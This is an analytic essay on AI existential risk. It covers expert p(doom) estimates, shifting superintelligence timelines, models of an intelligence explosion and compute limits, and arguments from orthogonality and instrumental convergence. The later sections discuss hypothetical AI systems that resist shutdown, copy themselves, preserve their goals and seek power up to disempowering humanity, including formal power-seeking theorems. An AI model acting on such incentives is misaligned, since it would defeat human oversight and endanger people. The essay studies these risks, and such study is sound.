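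Coxon sees incidents such as the Hugging Face breach as early signs of a possible catastrophe, and said they helped persuade him to speak out. Hall also interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents so far as security failures that better practice could address. Dinaburg won't predict the future, and he admits that alignment looks much harder to work on than security.

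Several other researchers have given numerical estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares Geoffrey Irving's estimate with one attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's estimate.

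| Who | Estimate | Of what | When, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | about 3% | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | No date |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI killing all humans | Within ten years |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" | No date |
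| Irving, October 2026 | about 50% | Everyone dying | No date |
| Christiano, November 2026 | 50% | Things ending disastrously | If development continues as fast as possible |
| Williams, September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

At the other extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* lists LeCun at under 0.01%.

These estimates concern different events and periods, so it would be a mistake to use them to rank people by how worried they are. Suppose Hubinger's ten-year figure were exactly 10%. The chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54% if the yearly risk stayed constant, but barely above 10% if he thinks nearly all the danger falls within the next ten years.

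The conditions attached to an estimate can matter just as much. Someone might accept Williams's 70% without regulation or a slowdown, but think there is a 60% chance of getting one of them and that it would cut the risk to 10%. Their overall estimate would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%. The people cited here are also those whose estimates made the news, and a researcher who thinks the risk is 2% is unlikely to make headlines by saying so.

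### How forecasts moved in November 2026

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project moved their estimates of when superintelligence might arrive sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were responding to a METR report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a system would be so good that a company would rather keep it than the best human research team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

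Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected superintelligence by 2030.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a great deal. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, though some of these figures are rough reconstructions from his other forecasts. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had delayed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. By April, Kokotajlo's date for the full automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029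 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

Forecasters should update on new evidence, but the November evidence also showed that the group's model had a serious fault. Less than three months earlier, an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report had under a 4% chance even in the model's most aggressive version. They haven't established why the model was wrong. Simpler projections, which extend recent trends, also give dates between 2027 and mid-2028, so the new forecast doesn't depend on the model alone.

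Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. He points out that METR measured how much AI helps with AI research, and a system could be superb at helping with that research but still lack the data needed to master other fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he found that the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI had measured internally.

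The word "timelines" also causes confusion because people use it for different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several, including the creation of a particular system, the point after which people can no longer change course, and everyone's death. Two people who both say "2030" may therefore disagree by years about when the same event will happen.

### Why nobody has a track record

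Survey answers about dates are very sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. Even with the same definition, changing how the question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

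Forecasters have some record on smaller questions. Superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI won gold in July 2025. The forecast was badly off, but an advocate chose the example. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at a longer list of experts' predictions about AI milestones and found that six dates were too early and six too late, which doesn't suggest a consistent bias.

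Forecasts of extinction are different because nobody will ever be able to score them properly. Nobody would be alive to do so after an extinction, and survival is only weak evidence against a high estimate. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk over the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and you trust them equally. If humanity survives the decade, you should trust the second slightly more, by about 52% to 48%.

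Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend watching for nearer events that would force people to revise their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or largely automating more than half of AI research. Either event could show that expectations of slow progress were wrong, but not that catastrophe is coming.

The surveys are good evidence that a substantial number of AI researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't reliably show whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 50%. The reasons researchers give are more useful than their estimates, which averaging can't make reliable because none of the respondents has experience with superintelligence.

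### Speed, motives and power

Those reasons depend on the answers to three questions. How fast could AI improve once it does most of the research on its successors? Would a superintelligent system have goals that bring it into conflict with people? If so, could it overpower them, or could people and other AI systems stop it?

The questions are separate enough that a person who expects superintelligence next year but is confident of its good intentions could be less afraid than someone who expects it in 2060 without that confidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that society needs a plan in either case. They also disagreed about how such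 systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AI systems mostly seem nice.

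## Whether AI could quickly improve itself far beyond human level

I. J. Good thought that the first machine able to design better machines than people can would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. His reasoning doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. If the improvements kept shrinking, the machines could go on improving forever without ever becoming much better than the first.

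### The assumption behind the argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into premises that a critic can attack separately. "Singularity" is his name for the intelligence explosion.

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

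Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers deliberately chose cautious time periods, and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the last two steps.

To get past human level, developers need a method that they can extend. Machine learning can be extended, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but it doesn't give people a way to create anything smarter.

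The step to superintelligence needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine would still build a better one, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

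Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the built-in obstacles, but he still found an intelligence explosion plausible. He argued that fairly small differences in design ability, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. Chalmers thought an explosion was most likely to be prevented by people, or the machines themselves, choosing not to build the next generation. The limits that AI companies proposed in late 2026 would be an example of such a choice.

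The argument for an intelligence explosion also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It requires that AI have some ability it can use to improve that same ability, such as programming, and that the abilities people care about improve along with it. The second condition is more plausible for scientific skill than for wisdom, so AI's abilities could be as uneven after an explosion as they are now.

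### A simple growth model

Recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly use software quality in place of intelligence because it is easier to measure. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, software quality has doubled.

Let r be the number of doublings in software quality that each doubling of research effort produces. More exactly, if a laboratory permanently doubles its effort, progress speeds up, then slows to its old pace after r further doublings in quality.

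Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When software quality doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, which multiplies the pace by 2^r. But the easier ideas are gone, and in the simplest case the next doubling is twice as hard, so it takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last one. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for each doubling | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
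|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the previous one | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | Same as the previous one | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times the previous one | 30 years | 273 years |

When r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, about 7.7 times as long as the first doubling (1 ÷ (1 − 0.87)). Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. When r is 0.7, quality keeps rising but more and more slowly, and the tenth doubling takes six and a half years. Other assumptions about how difficulty rises would change the speeds somewhat, but not the dividing line at r = 1.

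Software can't improve without limit, because any given ability must require some minimum amount of computation, so any such curve has to flatten. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises another limit that growth may reach first. Each turn of the feedback loop takes physical time, and super-exponential growth would probably end once that time can't get any shorter. In the r = 1.2 example, after 18 doublings, the next takes only a month. If developers needed at least a month to train and test each generation, and each generation brought one doubling, the acceleration would stop there.

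That wouldn't necessarily make the result safe. Eighteen doublings are a 260,000-fold improvement, and software would still be doubling every month.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) he argues that nobody has given good reason to expect their intelligence to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. Rapid growth often ends early. World population, for example, had been growing hyperbolically, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026.

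In one of Nick Bostrom's models, a machine takes 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent. After 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and its intelligence heads toward infinity as the 18th month ends. Thorstad begins by arguing that growth this unusual carries a heavy burden of proof, and that a few suggestive considerations aren't enough to make it credible.

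Good ideas also become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold. An AI that replaced human researchers would still be left with the harder discoveries.

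Another objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the process can never go more than ten times as fast. This is a strong objection to infinite growth but a much weaker one to existential risk, because AI research that went ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year. That would leave little time for the gradual correction that Yann LeCun expects.

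Physical constraints could also slow AI's self-improvement. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, denser circuits are hard to keep cool, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits apply mainly to hardware. Better software can get more out of existing chips, but only up to a point.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

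This last argument is flawed because whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad is right that people who predict an intelligence explosion need to specify what is growing, but so does anyone who says it is growing slowly.

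He objects to Chalmers's example of Turing for two reasons. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

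Bostrom calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. He supports this with the history of computing, in which capacity doubled about every 18 months while, he assumes, effort stayed roughly constant.

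Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. He argues that some of Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as better data and faster hardware, are realistic ways to improve a system but don't show that improvement would continue for long. Others, such as a single brilliant software insight, are possibilities for which Bostrom gives no evidence.

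### Acceleration despite diminishing returns

Diminishing returns slow progress, but it can still accelerate if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further progress. The growth model already includes diminishing returns, since each doubling is harder than the last.

Thorstad's own figures for chips illustrate this. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of research effort, so r is about 5. Each doubling of capacity took more research effort than the one before, but if computers had been doing the research, and their contribution had grown in line with their capacity, progress would have accelerated dramatically.

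The same calculation weakens one of Thorstad's points against Bostrom. Thorstad concludes from the eighteenfold increase in effort that recalcitrance was rising. The effort per doubling did rise, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit, and the effort for each additional transistor on a chip fell more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad's other point still holds, because a transistor isn't a unit of intelligence.

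Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply directly to the sceptics in *Rebooting the Singularity* by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This seems right, since the danger comes from a system that people can't correct, and such a system could exist well before anything reached the limits of physics. Refuting hyperbolic growth doesn't show that progress would be slow enough to manage.

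### DeepMind's growth factors and pathways

AI could also advance very quickly without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate the growth of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by multiplying three yearly trends from the past decade. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

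The estimate is uncertain because errors in the three factors compound. Some recent studies put the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year, which would raise the total to more than 22 times a year. But spending can't grow 2.5 times a year forever. Even with no growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, even if the best models stopped improving, a job they can do today with $1 billion of computing would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

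How far this would take AI beyond human level is another matter. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth yields steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues leave both possibilities open and describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time:

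- scaling, which means building larger versions of the systems that reached AGI
- a paradigm shift, in which researchers discover a better kind of AI
- collectives, in which many AGI systems achieve together what none could alone
- recursive self-improvement

Not all of the pathways depend on r. If AI turned out to be bad at research, a company could still reach superintelligence by scaling, though it would probably take longer.

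Genewein and colleagues also discuss frictions that could slow or halt progress. High-quality training data could run out, though models may be able to learn from data they generate by acting in simulations or in the real world. More advanced models may need so much computing power that they remain expensive despite efficiency gains. Investment could slow, and the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Regulation or a lack of ways for AI to act in the physical world could also hold it back. Nobody knows when such frictions would start to dominate. Genewein and colleagues expect them to make growth level off eventually, in an S-shaped curve, but this could happen just above human level or very far beyond it.

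### Estimates of r

Estimates of r so far fall on both sides of 1. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson used evidence from several kinds of software, including programs for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints. When Kirk-Giannini posted the draft online, a reader questioned its central estimate of 1.51 for linear programming, having found 1.077 in the paper it cited. Kirk-Giannini replied that he had meant to use a simpler calculation from the same paper, which gave 1.66. The reader also noticed a misprint in the 90% range, which should have been 0.82 to 2.42. That range includes both slowing growth and an explosion, and it applies to linear programming software rather than AI.

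The same reader raised a deeper objection to the assumption that doubling computing power doubles research effort. Copies of one AI share blind spots, and the reader argued that science advances through disagreement between people with different ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

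The disagreement could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose r is 1.2, but doubling the number of copies multiplies useful effort by only 2^0.7, an increase of about 62%. Each doubling in software quality then leads to only 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 further doublings, so progress slows down. Developers might avoid this by training AI researchers to differ from each other, but nobody knows how much that would help.

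*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* deals with the uncertainty by running a model many times with different inputs. The inputs were:

- an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times when AI takes over AI research
- a 60% chance that progress then accelerates
- room for software to become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient

About 60% of the runs produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20% produced at least ten. The modellers chose the input ranges mostly by judgement, so these percentages summarise their beliefs and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

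The initial speed-up may matter as much as r. At DeepMind's rate of 3 times a year, algorithms take about seven and a half months to double in efficiency. If automation made research eight times as fast, the next doubling would take about one month. With r at 1.2, the explosion would be over in about seven months, unless something stopped it earlier. With r at 0.7, progress would slow from the start, but software would still improve a thousandfold in about two and a half years, compared with more than six at today's pace. People could therefore have too little time to respond even without an explosion in the strict sense.

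### Do chips limit research?

The argument for rapid self-improvement assumes that more thinking produces more progress, but AI systems doing research would also have to test their ideas, and experiments take computing power. If a laboratory ran a thousand times as many of these systems on the same hardware, each would have at most a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

The dispute is over how well thinking can replace experiments. Demirer and colleagues fitted a formula to programmers and their AI tools, and found that AI and human effort were poor substitutes. If AI researchers and chips were equally poor substitutes, the same formula implies that unlimited researchers with a fixed number of chips would raise output by only 26%. If they were better substitutes, so that output was proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the number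 of chips, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would produce ten times as much, and adding more could raise output without limit.

Those who expect an intelligence explosion can point out that better software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same hardware. If a training method halves the computing power needed for a given result, the laboratory can run twice as many such experiments. Skeptics reply that discoveries made on small models don't always work on large ones, and that experiments on the largest models still require a lot of computing power, however clever the researchers are.

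OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks. In August, the number of experiments per researcher was higher than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers were also using AI agents more, but the company's computing power had grown a great deal too, so the figures don't show which caused the increase.

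In the same month, OpenAI restricted where GPT-6 Astra could run because the model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, Astra's class of models used 59% less computing power in the training work that OpenAI tracked. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. So OpenAI had more useful experiments than chips to run them on, as one would expect if computing power were a real constraint. The episode doesn't show how much faster research would go with more chips, or how much researchers could achieve with the same number by planning better.

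### What the laboratories report

In that report, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was relying on its own metrics. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that, according to Fortune, would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

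By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. One team stopped holding office hours to help colleagues with their experiments, apparently because people were asking agents instead.

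An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's, though. OpenAI found that very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. They succeeded more often than at the start of the year, but more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to enlarge or deploy a model. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement. It also expected overall research progress to grow more slowly than its measures of AI use.

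According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic said that over the summer its developers used AI to write more than 80% of the code for its AI systems, but had to check it line by line. Yang, a researcher quoted in the article, called verification the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. If an AI can't tell whether its new design is an improvement, self-improvement could stop after one round. Testing a training method, unlike checking a mathematical proof, may require a long and expensive experiment.

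People with access to the strongest models expect the remaining human role in AI development to shrink. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that internal results give him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. He expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development over the next few years, and he calls for extreme caution. His access to those results is a reason to take his forecast seriously, but outsiders can't inspect them, which is a reason to want them published.

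### The measurement that would settle it

METR's finding in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate is the best public sign that automation is speeding up AI research. But it doesn't show whether r is above 1. In the growth model, progress would double in speed if research effort rose 1.8 times with r at 1.2, or 2.7 times with r at 0.7. The two cases look the same at first, but only the case with r at 1.2 leads to an explosion.

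To tell them apart, a laboratory would have to let AI do nearly all the research, keep the number of chips fixed, and record how long each doubling in software quality takes. It could measure quality by the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard on tasks that the developers had kept secret. This test would measure the output of research, whereas OpenAI's figures on agent workdays and tokens mostly measure the inputs. Varying the number of chips between otherwise similar projects would also show how strongly computing power limits progress.

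Suppose the first doubling took 30 days. The next two would take about 26 and 23 days if r were 1.2, or about 37 and 45 days if r were 0.7. Real results would be noisier, but a few doublings could be enough to show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. But a full-scale test would itself be recursive self-improvement. If r were 1.2, the third doubling would end on about day 79, and the model's infinite series of doublings would finish about five months later. Laboratories could start with small models and few chips, which would be much safer, though r might be different at the frontier.

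## Whether a superintelligent system would seek power

Even if a laboratory knew that its AI was improving at an accelerating rate, it might not know what the resulting system would do. A system could be far more capable than people and still leave them in charge if none of its goals conflicted with that. The argument that it would seek power rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

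### Does intelligence improve a system's goals?

Bostrom gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point on it represents a possible agent, including a highly intelligent one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

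Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant hold that reason requires us to act morally, which suggests that a more rational being would also be more moral. On this view, a superintelligence that aimed to turn the planet into paperclips would realise that this was wrong and stop.

Bostrom avoids the objection by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man's indifference may be irrational, but he could still plan very well, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack whatever that understanding requires and still be very good at achieving its goals.

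Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk fails under this definition. As they reconstruct it, the case rests on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. A system that people couldn't control would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. People can reflect on their goals, and someone who grew up caring only about paperclips could come to see that as silly. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes its goal as given. Chess programs have plenty of instrumental intelligence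 but no information about the world outside the board.

The natural reply is that escaping human control takes breadth, not moral insight. A system would need the instrumental skill of understanding computers, institutions and people well enough to make plans involving them. General-purpose models already apply such skills well beyond a single domain such as chess. A system could also reflect on its goals and still keep them, because it would need some standard to judge them by, and the obvious one is what it already cares about. A paperclip maximiser might understand every objection to its goal but keep it because giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips. People revise their goals partly because they have many that conflict.

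This reply shows that a superintelligence could keep a terrible goal, not that it would, and the same is true of the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the mere possibility and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. How likely it is depends on which goals training produces, which the thesis doesn't address.

### Why a coffee robot would want to stay switched on

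In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was carefully designed. Without that care, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists the "basic drives" that Omohundro expected in any advanced AI: to improve itself, be rational, preserve its goals, avoid fooling itself with counterfeit success, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

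Bostrom prefers not to use the word "drives" because it suggests an urge. Few people have an urge to fill out a tax return, but most do it because the trouble they would face otherwise would interfere with other things they want. He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list is similar to Omohundro's: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

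Yann LeCun objects that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone builds it in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known answer is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. An unfinished task gives the robot a reason to preserve itself, even without a fear of death or any other urge to survive. Bostrom makes the same point about any goal that extends into the future.

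A machine with a goal has an instrumental reason to survive, whether or not anyone builds that reason in, though LeCun is right that a designed machine need not value its own existence. The strength of that reason depends on the goal. The coffee robot's reason lasts only until the coffee arrives, and a rule against hurting people could easily outweigh it. Clark also mentions the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to design agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences, so that they wouldn't have the usual incentive to resist shutdown.

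For software, keeping the same goal may matter more than survival. An AI that can copy itself might accept losing one copy as long as the others were working toward the same goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Ward, Semler and a co-author, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal never neglects the means to it while still having it. That may be correct, but an AI that compares possible futures by its present goal would usually still choose one in which it keeps that goal, because more of what it now wants would happen there.

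### Three outcomes against one

A simple example can test how far we can predict an agent's behavior without knowing its goals. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, such as being switched off for good. The right door leads to three, and the agent can pick whichever it likes best. To represent complete ignorance about its goals, we assign each of the four outcomes an independent random value from the same distribution.

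Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Three of the four outcomes are behind the right door, so an agent with random goals goes right 75% of the time. With 99 outcomes on the right and one on the left, it would go right 99% of the time. These agents go right because the outcome they want is probably there, not because they care about staying switched on or having options for its own sake.

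Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into theorems. Their model has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. They define the power of a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

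- V*(s, γ) is the most total reward the agent can earn starting from s.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer change it.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.
- The average is over many possible reward functions, since power is supposed to be useful for many goals. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

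If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other permanent state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two numbers. A choice among three permanent states gives 3/4. Power in this sense is a general ability to get what one wants, and it need not involve control over anyone.

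Turner and colleagues proved that a choice that offers a copy of everything another choice offers, plus more, tends to bring more power and to be optimal for most reward functions. The theorem has some conditions about which states the agent can reach by other routes. "Most" here refers to most of the ways to rearrange any given reward function's rewards among the states. In the example with the doors, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be arranged in 24 ways, and the highest reward is behind the right door in 18 of them.

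Being switched off is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. So if an agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, avoiding being switched off is optimal under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. With the same rules of movement and almost any other scoring system, the best strategy would usually still be to avoid the ghosts. Critics, including LeCun, think people who fear power-seeking AI are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues answer that the result comes from the structure of the game.

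The theorems apply to perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe, and even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. Designers also don't pick rewards at random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that agents learn. Clark reports that Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is also theoretical. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

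### How strong are the biases?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random desires. In a single choice between two acts, he finds that those desires are as likely to favour one act as the other, whatever the acts are. With more acts, or a series of choices, he finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its own desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later.

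The preference for the right-hand door is an example of the last bias. Gallow stresses that this bias isn't toward survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to many possible futures and the safe option to only one. Random desires, unlike people's, don't favour living, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

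The outcomes an agent cares about can also include the steps it took to reach them. An AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to disempower humanity. Bostrom's argument works only if such reluctance is unusual or weak, and Gallow doesn't think anyone can establish that by reasoning alone.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who choose a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. Similarly, a superintelligence could be very unlikely to exterminate humanity even if it is more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

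The time and effort required and the chance of failure also affect whether an agent seeks power. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work. In the doors example, suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right-hand door opens only half the time, and an agent that fails to open it gets 0. The share of agents that try that door is the chance of success multiplied by 3/4, so it falls from 75% to 37.5%.

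Clark replies that the argument for resisting human control doesn't depend on goals being random. If a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down early makes success less likely, and this follows from the goal itself. The argument applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect human intervention to correct any of its mistakes. An agent that was unsure what it ought to do might want people to be able to stop it. Clark also concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

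In an online discussion, Gallow defended his way of drawing desires at random as the most natural he could find and invited critics to propose a better one. The deeper problem is that training doesn't draw goals at random. It may make dangerous goals much rarer than a random draw would, or more common if it rewards deception or relentless pursuit of a score.

### From wanting power to disempowering humanity

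Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that supporters of the argument establish a modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one. He separates three:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

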